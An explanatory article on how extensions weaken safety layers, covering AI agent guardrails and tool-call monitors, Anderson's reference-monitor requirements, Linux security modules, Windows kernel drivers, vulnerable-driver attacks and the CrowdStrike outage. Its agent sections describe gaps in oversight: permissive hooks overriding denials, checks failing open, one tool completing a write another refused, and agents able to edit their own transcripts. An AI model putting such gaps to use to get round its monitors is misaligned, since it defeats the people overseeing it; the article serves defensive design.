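# How Extensions Undermine Safety Layers in AI Agent Frameworks

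## Extensions, safety layers and the boundary between them

An extension is code or configuration added to a program by someone other than its makers. Examples include browser add-ons, device drivers, editor plugins and AI agent skills. The program that loads an extension is its host, which may be an operating-system kernel, a browser or an agent framework (the software that connects a language model to files, commands and online services). Most hosts also have a safety layer, which consists of the checks, permission rules and monitors that limit what a program or agent may do. Many hosts load extensions alongside this layer, where an extension can switch off the checks, replace them or act before they run. Designers of operating systems ran into this problem decades ago, followed by designers of browsers and the Java language, and agent frameworks now have it too.

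A host lets extensions attach at particular places, called extension points. *Extending Applications Safely and Efficiently* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) describes how this works in ordinary applications. A developer ties each extension to one location in the host. Whenever a thread of the host (one running sequence of instructions) reaches that location, it jumps into the extension's code. A hook, or callback, is a function or command that the host runs at a set moment, such as just before an agent deletes a file. An extension therefore often runs as part of the host, with the host's powers.

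### One turn of an agent's loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. In its example, a user wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The framework sends this request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for the framework to perform an action, in this case searching the mailbox. The model only produces text, so nothing happens until the framework acts on the call. Safety checks take place before it does. If they allow the call, the framework runs the search and returns the result to the model, which replies with the next tool call. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead.

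*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) breaks the check into smaller steps. The monitor suspends the tool call, works out the state the call would leave the system in, and tests that state against the policy. If the policy forbids it, the monitor blocks the call, discards the projected state and sends the agent an explanation so it can try something else. Otherwise, the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current one.

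A guardrail is a check in an agent framework that inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls and can stop them. Developers can put one on the user's request, the tool call, its result or the final answer. The tool call matters most here because it is the last point before something changes outside the model. Frameworks commonly offer a hook at the same point, so an extension and a safety check may both handle the same request. Stopping an action in time is also difficult. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six frameworks, found that none fully stopped actions, and placed the fix outside the framework.

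Checks can also run below the tool-call layer. A tool call to run a script is one declared action, but the script may then open files and network connections that the call did not include. *Kairos* (2026) explains that a monitor at the tool-call layer captures only the actions an agent declares, whereas one at the host's input/output layer captures every event, provided the isolation around the agent leaves no other channel. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, before the kernel carries them out. Lower-level events reveal less about what an action means, which makes rules harder to write. A monitor of clicks and keystrokes misses little, but a rule such as "comment on this one issue and touch nothing else" is hard to express in terms of clicks.

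### Anderson's requirements

The usual standard for judging such a monitor comes from a study for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). It reported the work of a panel on computers that people with different security clearances would share. The panel's main concern was a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs to attack the operating system. According to the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, such a user could add to parts of the operating system or temporarily replace them, a description that also fits a hostile extension.

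The panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, nobody can rely on its verdicts.
- It must run on every reference. If the system suspends it for some group of programs, those programs become "part of the security apparatus" and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
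- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it lifted that restriction for most of the operating system, even when it was working on a user's behalf, so the check did not always run. GCOS III itself did not qualify as the reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify, and testers had already broken into it in a number of exercises.

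The remark about exempt programs led to the later idea of a trusted computing base, which is all the code that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A fifty-line plugin that runs inside the checking program becomes part of the trusted computing base when the host loads it, even if nobody has read it. In agents, the trusted computing base often includes the model too. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as a basic difficulty, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. If a monitor correctly refuses 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1 per cent.

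Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, bear directly on extensions. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, not only in normal running but also during recovery, shutdown and start-up, when many hosts load their extensions. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed.

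Neither principle carries over easily to agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent can choose among several plans for the same task, each requiring different permissions, so the permissions a task needs can't be fixed beforehand. One tool call can also trigger effects in other tools, agents and services that a check on the original call may miss.

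Researchers can measure complete mediation by counting. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents called Anima OS, originally claimed that Anima OS mediated all 123 paths from agent to system. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which Anima OS mediated 43, and the author withdrew the claim. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in today's agents. Only 11 had carried over essentially unchanged, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. The researchers based most of these verdicts on documentation and design, but they tested 25 of the mechanisms in three coding agents and changed only two verdicts. In their tests, one tool could complete a file write that another had refused, which showed that a check outside the model holds only for the path it covers. Rules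 in the model's prompt met none of Anderson's requirements, because they reach the model in the same input as the untrusted text they are supposed to govern.

### What an interface can limit

An interface is the set of functions that a host offers to its extensions. It limits what an extension may request, but what the extension can do depends on the memory its code can reach and the rights the operating system gives the process it runs in.

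In-process code runs in the same operating-system process as the host. Unless something else restrains it, an in-process extension can bypass the interface and read or overwrite anything in the host's memory, including the permission list and the function that checks it. The extension also has the host's access rights, because the operating system grants rights to processes, and a file request looks the same whether it comes from the host's code or the extension's.

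Some designers have tried to use the programming language to restrain code inside a single process, with Java as the best-known attempt, but the results have been discouraging. *Secure Extensibility for System State Extraction via Plugin Sandboxing* (2019) describes how one developer tried to build a sandbox purely within Python and failed, so the whole Python process had to go into an external sandbox.

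A program can enforce its interface if it is what Saltzer and Schroeder called a protected subsystem. Such a subsystem has its own domain, so only its own procedures can reach its data directly, and other programs can call those procedures only at designated entry points. Today the common way to create one is to use a separate process. *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023) explains that the hardware memory management unit stops a process from reaching memory outside its own allocation. An extension in a separate process from the host therefore has to send the host a message, which the host can refuse.

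Running extensions in a separate process keeps them out of the memory of an application's other processes, but it does not protect the user's files if the operating system lets that process open them. Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, runs its extensions in a separate process called the extension host. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) describes this process as unsandboxed and able to reach the files on the user's computer. *Protect Your Secrets* (2024) therefore overstates the isolation when it says that the process confines extensions to the editor's official interface.

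To close that gap, a designer has to restrict rights as well as memory. Privilege separation does this by splitting a program so that the part that handles untrusted material lacks the authority of the part that acts. Zheng and colleagues apply least privilege to each extension. They treat every feature an extension needs, from memory to the ability to call a particular host function, as a resource, and the person who manages the deployment specifies which resources each extension gets.

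### Combining the answers of several checks

Hosts often run several checks on one tool call, some built in and some from extensions, so they need a rule for combining the answers. Suppose an agent asks to edit a file outside its project folder. A built-in path check returns "deny", as it does for all edits outside the folder. A built-in network check returns no answer, because the edit uses no network. An extension installed to reduce confirmation prompts returns "allow", as it does for every edit.

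Under a restrict-only rule, an added check can forbid an action but can never permit one that another check forbids. The path check's denial is therefore enough for the framework to refuse the edit, whatever order the checks run in, and the extension's "allow" has no effect. Under a "first answer wins" rule, the framework runs the checks in order and stops at the first one that returns "allow" or "deny". It refuses the edit if the path check is first, but if the extension is first, the edit goes ahead and the path check never runs.

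The difference holds in general. Let A₁ be the set of tool calls that check 1 does not deny, A₂ the same for check 2, and so on. Under the restrict-only rule, *n* checks together allow

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ,

that is, the calls that no check denies. One more check changes this to A ∩ Aₙ₊₁, which cannot contain anything that was not already in A. The result does not depend on what the new check does. Its author may have written it carelessly or with bad intent, and the worst it can do by its answers is block useful work.

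Now take a "first answer wins" list that allows the set S, and put a new check at the top. Call the set of calls it allows Y and the set it denies N. The framework now allows

Y ∪ (S \ N),

which is everything the new check approves, plus whatever the old list allowed and the new check does not deny. If Y contains a single call outside S, the framework permits something it used to refuse. In the example, suppose the agent has three possible actions: reading a project file, editing a project file, and editing a file elsewhere. The two built-in checks allow the first two. Adding the extension under the restrict-only rule leaves those two, while adding it at the top of a "first answer wins" list allows all three.

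*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a working restrict-only design called ARM. Every tool call goes through four layers, each of which returns "pass" or "deny". A single "deny" ends the evaluation and blocks the call, so no layer can override another's denial. ARM runs in a separate process, where the agent cannot modify the policy rules.

That separation is essential because the argument about sets assumes that A₁ to Aₙ don't change. If the checks share a process, a new check may be able to overwrite an old one so that it approves every call. A₁ then becomes the set of all calls, and the intersection grows even though the framework still computes it the same way. Overwriting the code that combines the answers has the same effect. So does rewriting the tool call after the other checks have passed it, since the call that runs is no longer the one they examined.

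### Failure, and four questions to ask of any host

A check can also crash, time out or never load. A host fails open if it then allows the action, and fails closed if it refuses. Failing open has the same effect as replacing the broken check with one that allows every call. A restrict-only rule prevents an attacker from gaining permissions by adding a check, but if the host fails open, the attacker may still gain many by breaking an existing one.

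Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to make refusal the default and to require a reason for access, partly because this makes faults easier to detect. When a mechanism wrongly refuses access, someone's work stops and people soon find the fault, but when it wrongly allows access, the fault may go unnoticed in normal use. Some current systems do follow this advice. When Li and colleagues fed broken replies to the model-based monitors of two coding agents, both monitors failed closed every time.

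Four questions test how well a host's safety layer stands up to the host's own extensions.

1. Where does the check run? The answer settles whether an extension shares memory with it, and whose authority the extension acts with.
2. Who can change it? Settings files and the order in which checks load count here as much as code does.
3. What happens when it is missing or fails? Documentation often covers the case where a check returns "deny" and leaves out the case where it returns nothing.
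4. Who would notice? A log is good evidence only if the program it describes cannot rewrite it, and Li and colleagues found that agents keep their transcripts in files that their own tools can modify.

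## Linux security modules: from loadable to built in

Linux lets an administrator load extra code, called kernel modules, into a running kernel. Most of them are device drivers or file systems, and each has the same access to memory as the kernel's own code. The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework lets developers add security checks at set points in the kernel, called hooks. These checks could at first be loaded as kernel modules too, until the kernel's developers removed that option in 2007. They have since made the hooks harder to alter, but have also reopened them to small programs that the kernel inspects before running.

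### Hooks in front of kernel objects

In standard Linux, the owner of a file decides who may use it. Several projects wanted stricter rules that ordinary users could not change, but they disagreed about what those rules should be. The US National Security Agency presented one of these projects, SELinux, to kernel developers. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) recounts that Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, preferred not to choose between the competitors and asked for a general framework in which changing the security model was "merely a matter of loading a different kernel module".

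Earlier security modules usually worked by intercepting system calls. A check at that level uses the file name a program has supplied, which may refer to a different file by the time the kernel opens it. The LSM framework places its hooks after the kernel has turned the name into an internal object and just before it uses that object. When a program creates a directory, the kernel looks for errors, applies the ordinary permission rules and then calls a hook, passing it the parent directory, the new entry and the requested permissions. If the hook returns an error, the kernel abandons the operation. A second hook runs once the directory exists so that the security module can label it, but this hook can't affect the result. USENIX's *The Loadable Security Module*, a report on the 2002 kernel summit, gives the number of hooks as about 150.

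Most of the hooks follow the restrict-only rule. A security module can refuse a request the kernel was about to allow, but the kernel does not call it for requests that the ordinary rules have already refused. Wright and colleagues chose this design largely to keep the changes small. The kernel drops many requests at the first error, so letting modules overturn those refusals would have required many more hooks. The design makes an exception for capabilities, which divide the powers of root (the administrator account) into separate privileges. Code that grants privileges must be able to permit requests, so a few hooks can override an ordinary refusal.

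The framework had no such rule for combining several security modules, because only one, the primary module, could register with it directly. When that module loaded, it called a registration function that pointed a global table of hooks at the module's own functions. The registration function would not replace a module that was already registered. A second module had to register with the first, which controlled whether to call it and how to use its results.

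If an administrator unloaded the primary module, the framework restored default functions that enforced only the traditional rules about root. The system then allowed everything the module alone had forbidden. Loading a module late also left gaps because existing files and processes had none of its labels. The module had to find and label them, or leave them to the ordinary rules.

All of this relied on modules using the registration function. Any kernel module had enough access to change the table directly.

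### The 2007 change

*security: Convert LSM into a static interface* (Morris, 2007) proposed building every security module into the kernel. Someone had suggested a new privilege to control who could unload a security module, but James Morris, one of the framework's maintainers, thought it simpler to remove unloading, which no module in the official kernel source needed. Torvalds merged a later version of the patch for kernel 2.6.24.

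Under the new arrangement, whoever builds the kernel chooses its security modules, and administrators set their options at boot. The kernel also stopped exporting the registration functions. Exporting a function or variable makes it available by name to loadable modules.

Morris gave two main reasons in the final version of the patch. There was no safe way to unload a security module, and the only users of the loadable interface were modules from outside the official source. He described these modules as "often binary-only, illegal, abusive of the API and dangerous", and gave the example of "silently re-vectoring SELinux". Re-vectoring means redirecting the table of hooks so that the kernel calls another module's function instead of SELinux's. An administrator could miss the change because SELinux's code and policy would still be present. Morris did not name or count the modules, so his message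 is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

### Objections and a compromise

The change drew complaints in October 2007. Torvalds (2007), in *Re: LSM conversion to static interface*, said he would reverse the change if people came forward with real uses for loadable security modules. He could see why a serious security model might belong in the kernel itself, where a module could not override it.

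Gruenbacher (2007), in a reply to Torvalds, called Morris's reasoning "idiotic". He argued that other security modules might be safe to unload even if SELinux wasn't, and that the patch had also removed loading, which was a greater loss. Ordinary kernel modules had done plenty of damage, yet nobody had made those impossible to load. He added that most security modules do nothing until an administrator loads a policy, so anyone trusted to load the policy could also be trusted to load the module. This is a good answer to the worry about late loading, but it doesn't address Morris's example, in which a module displaces a policy already in force.

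Jan Engelhardt answered Torvalds with a working module, MultiAdmin, which gave several administrators root's powers under separate user IDs so that it was clear who owned which file. It also allowed for partial administrators, such as professors who needed to manage their students' files and processes. The module used no labels, so it did not have to be loaded at boot. Morris accepted that this appeared to meet Torvalds's test for reversing the change.

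MultiAdmin was an awkward example, though, because it granted rights. It let a partial administrator ignore file permissions, then used its own hooks to block actions that a partial administrator shouldn't take. Giacomo Catenazzi objected that security modules were supposed only to take rights away. If MultiAdmin's checks failed, the user would have more access than Linux normally gives.

Crispin Cowan, one of the framework's designers, objected that developers would now have to reboot to test each change to a security module, whereas unloading one, though risky, only sometimes crashed the machine. Companies that had to run a vendor's build of the kernel, he added, could no longer try a security module the vendor had not included, and anyone who wanted a permanent, built-in module could already write one. Adrian Bunk saw some benefit in the inconvenience because it would push people to submit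 their modules for inclusion in the kernel. Casey Schaufler, who had written a security module himself, replied that authors kept their work private because such proposals met with hostility.

The discussion also exposed the weakness of a "first answer wins" rule, which lets the first module decide whether the others are consulted. Engelhardt found that SELinux was the only module in the kernel that passed requests on to a second one. David Quigley pointed out that a module that approved everything could therefore bypass every module behind it.

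Serge Hallyn showed that a security module can do harm even under the restrict-only rule, because some programs handle a refusal badly. In his example, a privileged program reads sensitive data and creates a file for it. A module stops the program from transferring the file to a protected account, but the program ignores the error and writes the data anyway, leaving it in a file owned by an ordinary user.

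As a compromise, Arjan van de Ven proposed a build-time option that would let each distributor or user decide whether to permit loadable security modules. In *LSM: loadable or static?*, Edge (2007) reported growing agreement that this was reasonable, and Chris Wright, the framework's official maintainer, called it decent. The kernel nevertheless kept the static interface.

Both arrangements offered limited protection because, as a reader of Edge's article pointed out, rootkits (malicious code that hides inside a system) are not restricted to the symbols the kernel exports. Exporting only determines which names the kernel will look up for a module as it loads, and code already running in the kernel can reach the same memory without the name. The 2007 change therefore did not protect SELinux from a hostile module, though it ended official support for replacing security modules at run time.

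### Read-only hooks, with one exception

In February 2017, Morris's *security: introduce CONFIG_SECURITY_WRITABLE_HOOKS* prepared for the next step, which was to make the tables themselves read-only after boot. The kernel fills in such data while it starts and then marks the memory as read-only, so later attempts to overwrite it cause a fault. This stops an attacker who has found a bug that allows writing to kernel memory. It helps less against an attacker who can already run code in the kernel, because the kernel also controls which memory is read-only.

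SELinux needed an exception because start-up software could disable it through a file before loading a policy, a feature meant for machines where changing the kernel's boot options was hard. Disabling SELinux this way meant removing its hooks, which required writable tables. Morris therefore added a setting that kept the tables writable in any kernel built with this feature. The setting covered every security module, so it also left the other modules' hooks exposed. Morris put a warning in the option's description and recommended disabling SELinux with a boot option instead.

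The exception lasted six years. Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, removed it in March 2023 with *selinux: remove the runtime disable functionality* (Moore, 2023), after several years of persuading the larger distributions to stop relying on it. He gave the read-only protection as the real motivation. Before the removal, the kernel printed an error and paused for 15 seconds whenever someone used the feature, to discourage its use. Only one person reported a visible problem during that time, on a system for testing kernels, and the boot option solved it.

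The file still exists, but writing to it now only produces an error message. The "disabled" setting in SELinux's configuration file can also mislead an administrator, because it leaves SELinux in the kernel without a policy, and SELinux starts working if someone loads one. Turning it off completely now requires control of the boot options.

### Signing and lockdown

Read-only tables don't control which code may enter the kernel. Linux 3.7, released in December 2012, added support for signed modules. The person who builds the kernel signs each module with a private key, and the kernel checks the signature before loading the module. If enforcement is on, the kernel refuses any module without a valid signature, even when root tries to load it. A signature identifies who approved a module and reveals later tampering, but a signed module may still contain mistakes, and it runs with full access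 to kernel memory.

Signing has little value if root can change the running kernel by another route. Linux 5.4, released in November 2019, therefore added kernel lockdown, a security module within the LSM framework. Its "integrity" mode blocks features that would let root modify the running kernel, such as writing directly to kernel memory and loading unsigned modules. A stricter "confidentiality" mode also blocks features that could reveal secrets held in the kernel. An administrator can tighten lockdown on a running system but must reboot to loosen it. Lockdown is optional, and without it root has nearly the same authority as the kernel.

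### BPF programs and the verifier

In 2020, Linux 5.7 reopened the LSM hooks to code loaded at run time, but only in the restricted form of BPF programs. These are small programs that run inside the kernel. Each is loaded as bytecode, instructions for a simple virtual machine, and the kernel checks it before running it. Engineering Everything with eBPF's *Linux Security Module (LSM)* describes how administrators can use them to test a new policy or respond to a threat without rebuilding the kernel or rebooting. Cowan had defended much the same conveniences in 2007.

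This design works with the read-only tables because a built-in module, the BPF LSM, registers a default function on every hook at boot, and BPF programs attach to those functions later. The tables never change, and Moore's 2023 patch made the BPF module's table read-only along with the rest. By this time the framework also had a better way of combining the modules' decisions. Code in the slides *KRSI Updates and Progress*, which describe the project behind the BPF LSM, shows the kernel calling each module's function in turn and stopping at the first refusal. A BPF program that approves everything therefore can't cancel a refusal from SELinux, whereas a permissive first module could have done so in 2007.

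The part of the kernel that examines a BPF program is called the verifier. It follows the possible paths through the program, keeping track of what kind of value each register holds and how large or small it could be. It rejects the program if any path might

- read or write memory outside the areas open to it,
- use a value that the program never set,
- run without end, or
- call a kernel function that programs of its type may not use.

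For a program on a security hook, the verifier also checks that the return value is one the hook allows. An ordinary kernel module gets no comparable check.

These checks test whether a program is safe to run, not whether its policy is sensible. A program that refuses every attempt to open a file could pass, as could one that never refuses anything. The verifier also doesn't check who wrote the program. The kernel relies instead on the privileges of the user who loads it, so anyone with enough privilege can add or remove a program. Once a program is removed, its hook returns to the default function, which blocks nothing, so actions that only this program had blocked become possible again. The verifier is also part of the trusted computing base, because a bug in it could let an unsafe program through.

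### TOMOYO's attempt to load at run time

The old dispute returned in 2024, partly because the BPF module slowed the kernel. Its default functions added a call to every hook, and the kernel made these calls indirectly, looking up an address each time. In *Reduce overhead of LSMs with static calls*, KP Singh proposed fixing the calls in place at boot, when the kernel already knows every security module it contains. Tetsuo Handa, who maintains the built-in security module TOMOYO, objected to that assumption in a reply to Singh (Handa, 2024). He said that his customers used only outside modules, which Red Hat could not build into its kernels because it could not support them.

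Handa requested official support for loadable security modules. Moore (2024), in *Re: LSM: allow loadable kernel module based LSM modules*, refused to add complexity that brought no benefit to the kernel or to the modules inside it. Handa then put a loading mechanism into TOMOYO itself. A small part of TOMOYO stayed in the kernel, and most of its code moved to a loadable module that registered its functions with the built-in part. Torvalds accepted the change for version 6.12. He later explained that he had taken it for a routine update because it touched only TOMOYO's own directory.

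Other maintainers noticed the change and objected to it. Moore (2024), in *TOMOYO's pull request for v6.12*, objected that TOMOYO was now managing its own hooks and overriding the framework. He acknowledged that this resembled the BPF LSM, but considered the BPF LSM a necessary exception that nobody should copy. Johansen (2024), in *tomoyo update for v6.12*, said that the change effectively let people bypass signed module loading, and that Ubuntu would have to disable TOMOYO because of it. On 3 October 2024, Moore posted a patch to reverse the change, writing in the commit message that it had met wide opposition and had almost no support beyond Handa.

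The episode shows how much protecting an extension point can depend on human review. A built-in security module had opened a new route around the framework, and the change reached the main source tree before the framework's maintainers could stop it. John Johansen did not oppose loadable security modules in principle. In a message two days later, he wrote that he would have liked to see Handa's approach explored within the framework, switched off by default. It would still have to deal with read-only hooks, code signing and the Spectre processor flaws, which have made kernel developers wary of indirect calls. He conceded that loadable security modules might be politically impossible.

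### Who checks a signed BPF program

Meanwhile, kernel developers were adding support for signed BPF programs. Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, explains why this was harder than signing a kernel module. Software outside the kernel adjusts a BPF program to suit the kernel version before loading it, so the program no longer matches a signature made earlier. Singh's solution, which the developers accepted for Linux 6.18, is to sign a small loader program that needs no adjustment. The kernel checks the loader's signature and runs it, and the loader then compares the main program with a stored hash, a short value computed from the program's contents that changes if they do.

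Blaise Boscaccy wanted the kernel to check both the loader and the main program. Under Singh's design, the kernel consults the security modules before the loader has examined the main program. Moore pointed out that a security module could therefore record a load as successful before it failed. Singh replied that checking a trusted loader was equivalent to checking everything, because a correct loader would reject an altered program. Alexei Starovoitov, a BPF maintainer, compared the loader to a self-extracting archive, whose signature covers the unpacking code. He added that signed kernel modules also depend on a trustworthy build system.

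James Bottomley rejected the comparison with modules because the code that loads a kernel module is part of the kernel, whereas a BPF loader is a separate program generated by a software library. The two sides agreed on what a correct loader would do but disagreed on whether a security module should have to rely on it. Singh's design does add the loader to the trusted computing base. That may be acceptable to an administrator who only wants to reject unsigned programs, but the objection is stronger where an audit log must show which programs actually loaded.

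Starovoitov declined Boscaccy's patches. *security: Hornet LSM* (Boscaccy, 2026) later proposed a security module that would have the kernel check the hashes itself, so that users could require the kernel to verify a signature on all the code running inside it. Hornet determines how much of a BPF program a signature covers and leaves other security modules to decide whether that is enough.

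## Windows kernel drivers and the security software beside them

Windows loads drivers into its kernel much as Linux loads modules, but more companies supply its safety layer, because many Windows customers buy additional security products from companies other than Microsoft. These products, known as endpoint protection or endpoint detection and response (EDR), monitor what programs do and block whatever looks like an attack. Many include a kernel driver, which is both an extension of Windows and part of its safety layer. That driver shares the kernel with drivers for printers, graphics cards and whatever else the owner has installed.

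### Equal power in one kernel

Windows gives security drivers several extension points. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) describes callbacks that report each new process or thread, and filter drivers that monitor programs creating, deleting or changing files. Some of these let the driver block the action. The kernel stores its record of callbacks in kernel memory, which also holds the security driver's code and data. As with Linux modules, every other loaded driver can reach that memory, because all loaded drivers "share the same memory space" (*Microsoft Defender Will Be Defended*, 2022).

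An EDR product usually has a second part that runs outside the kernel, in user mode. *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* (Monzani, Parata and colleagues, 2026) explains that this part contains the detection logic, while the driver provides access to privileged resources. Since version 8.1, Windows has been able to protect such processes so that even an administrator cannot end them. The kernel enforces this protection, but it does not restrict code that runs in the kernel.

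Attackers who already have administrator rights may still want a driver. Getting a malicious one signed is risky, so they often use a legitimate signed driver that contains a flaw, which is known as "bring your own vulnerable driver". Typically, the driver performs a powerful operation for any program that requests it, without checking whether the program should have that power. The maker may have fixed the flaw long ago, but the old version still has its signature.

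Criminals use this method widely. In March 2026, ESET's *EDR killers explained* counted almost 90 tools in active use for disabling security products. Of these, 54 relied on vulnerable drivers, using 35 different drivers in total. The count doesn't measure how many victims were affected. Monzani and colleagues ran 8,779 malware samples, which loaded 773 different signed drivers, inside a virtual machine that recorded kernel activity. Their system flagged suspicious behaviour in 48 drivers, and the researchers confirmed seven previously unreported vulnerable drivers. They had selected many of the drivers for using kernel functions that are open to abuse, so these figures can't show what share of all Windows drivers is flawed.

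### Kernel Patch Protection and the 2006 dispute

Microsoft's oldest defence in this area, Kernel Patch Protection, dates from 2005 and applies only to 64-bit Windows. It periodically checks selected kernel code and tables, including the table that directs system calls, and halts the machine if it finds a change. Rootkits made such changes to hide themselves, and antivirus vendors made them because Windows offered no official way to intercept some of the actions they wanted to block. James Morris complained about a similar practice in Linux modules, but on Windows the companies doing it included the largest makers of security software.

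The dispute became public in 2006, as Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista. McAfee took out a full-page newspaper advertisement accusing Microsoft of shutting security companies out of the kernel, and Symantec made similar complaints. Both said they would lose features, such as blocking programs by their behaviour and protecting their own products from tampering. Microsoft was also starting to sell security software, which made the restriction look like an attempt to weaken competitors. Microsoft replied that the rule also applied to its own products and that unofficial changes made the kernel unstable. Sophos, another antivirus company, said it could manage without patching the kernel.

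Under pressure from the European Commission, Microsoft agreed in October 2006 to add official interfaces, which it delivered with Vista's first service pack in 2008. These interfaces let a driver block a process from starting and limit one process's access to another, giving vendors a supported way to do much of what they had done by patching.

Kernel Patch Protection falls short of two of Anderson's requirements. It doesn't run on every access, so an alteration can take effect before the next check, and it isn't tamper-proof, because it runs with the same privilege as the drivers it is meant to restrain. Microsoft has acknowledged that it can't fully prevent a driver from bypassing the protection. It also doesn't cover other companies' security products, because the structures it checks belong to Windows. When it detects a change, it halts the machine, which is hard to miss but a crude way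 to raise an alarm.

### Driver signing

The 64-bit edition of Vista also began to require a signature on every kernel driver. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) describes the current certification programme. Microsoft vets the company that submits a driver, scans the driver for malware and requires compatibility test results. It then signs the driver with its own key.

Under an older, much looser programme, outside certificate authorities issued signing certificates to driver makers from the early 2000s. Checks on the makers' identities varied, and the programme gave "zero assurances" about the security or compatibility of their code. The makers kept the private keys, and thieves stole some of them. Microsoft closed the programme in 2021, but Windows continued to trust many of the old drivers. The newer programme has also had problems. Group-IB, a security company, reports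 that in 2022 researchers identified over 250 drivers and about 34 certificates and certification accounts as potentially compromised.

In April 2026, Microsoft began withdrawing trust from drivers signed under the old programme, except for reputable ones on an allow list. Each Windows 11 machine first goes through an evaluation that lasts at least 100 hours and three restarts. If every driver loaded during the evaluation satisfies the new policy, Windows starts to enforce it. If one doesn't, Windows keeps loading that driver and restarts the evaluation. Windows may therefore never enforce the policy on a machine that regularly uses an unapproved old driver, which avoids breaking equipment but leaves that machine less protected.

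Organisations can also write their own policy about which drivers may load. By default, such a policy can only add restrictions. Waxman describes an exception for companies with confidential or internal drivers, whose policy can extend trust if they sign it with one of the keys that control the machine's start-up process. Administrator rights alone are not enough to create this exception.

Signing makes it harder to load unapproved code and gives investigators a name to trace. As with signed Linux modules, it doesn't show that the code is free of mistakes. The certification tests can miss a flaw, which an attacker can then exploit in a legitimately certified driver.

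### The vulnerable-driver blocklist

Microsoft therefore keeps a list of signed drivers that Windows should block. Microsoft says it covers drivers that have known security flaws, behave maliciously, or get around Windows's security model without malicious intent. The list began as an optional feature of Windows 10 and has been on by default for all devices since the 2022 Windows 11 update, although users can still turn it off (Microsoft, 2022).

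Microsoft has had difficulty keeping the list current. In December 2021, it wrote that it regularly updated the list and distributed it through Windows Update. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years* reported that this had not been happening, which the security researcher Will Dormann had helped to expose. In October 2022, Microsoft released a fix so that older versions of Windows would receive the same list as Windows 11. Administrators who had checked that the feature was on would have had little reason to suspect that the list was out of date.

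Microsoft now normally updates the list with major Windows releases, once or twice a year, and users can install the latest version sooner as an optional update. Even the latest version is incomplete. Blocking a driver can disable a device or crash the machine, so Microsoft holds back some entries while manufacturers move their customers to a repaired version. The list Microsoft publishes for administrators usually contains more drivers than the one built into Windows. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) warned that the blocklist and a related Windows feature "do not adequately block known-vulnerable drivers" and that users could be confused about which drivers Windows was blocking.

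Updating the blocklist more often would help with known flaws, but the list can't include flaws that nobody has found yet, such as those in the seven drivers before Monzani and colleagues discovered them. Microsoft recommends an allowlist where possible, so that Windows refuses any driver the administrator hasn't approved. This matches Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default. An allowlist suits a company with a few standard computer models better than a household, which might buy any brand of printer.

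### Memory integrity

Signing and the blocklist control which drivers may enter the kernel. Memory integrity, also called hypervisor-protected code integrity (HVCI), limits what code can run there afterwards. A hypervisor is a layer beneath the operating system, usually used to run virtual machines. Windows uses it to isolate an area of memory from the ordinary kernel, and inside that area it checks that kernel code has a valid signature.

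The hypervisor also controls the permissions on the kernel's memory. It lets the processor run code from a page only after that code has passed the check, and it never lets a page be writable and executable at once. A driver that can write anywhere in ordinary kernel memory still can't add new instructions and run them, because it can't change those permissions. This avoids a weakness of read-only hooks in Linux, where the kernel itself controls which memory is read-only.

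Memory integrity prevents attackers from using a flawed driver to run arbitrary new code in the kernel, but they can still misuse a signed driver's existing functions, which have already passed the check. For example, it doesn't stop a driver from ending a security process when the wrong program requests it. Much of the kernel's data also has to remain writable for Windows to work. To prevent misuse of a driver's functions, Windows depends on the driver's maker having written proper checks or on someone having added the driver to the blocklist.

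Microsoft turns on memory integrity by default on most new Windows 11 devices, and users of other machines can opt in. When memory integrity is on, it also enforces the blocklist.

### The CrowdStrike outage

All of these measures are meant to protect the security product from other drivers, but on 19 July 2024 a security product's own driver failed. CrowdStrike sent customers of its EDR product, Falcon, a small file of detection settings, and Windows machines around the world began to crash.

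Microsoft examined crash reports and confirmed CrowdStrike's finding that Falcon's driver had tried to read memory outside the area available to it. CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, traced the error to a mismatch in the number of input values. The settings could refer to 21, but the code that supplied them provided only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything as the twenty-first value, so the driver did not need to read it. The new file required the driver to check that value, which made it read past the end of the list.

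This mistake would have ended only one process in an ordinary application, but Windows cannot safely restart a broken part of its kernel, so it halted the whole machine. Security drivers load early in start-up to catch malware that also loads early. So when an affected machine restarted, Falcon's driver loaded, read the same file and crashed again, often before the owner could repair the machine remotely. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines needed someone to remove it by hand.

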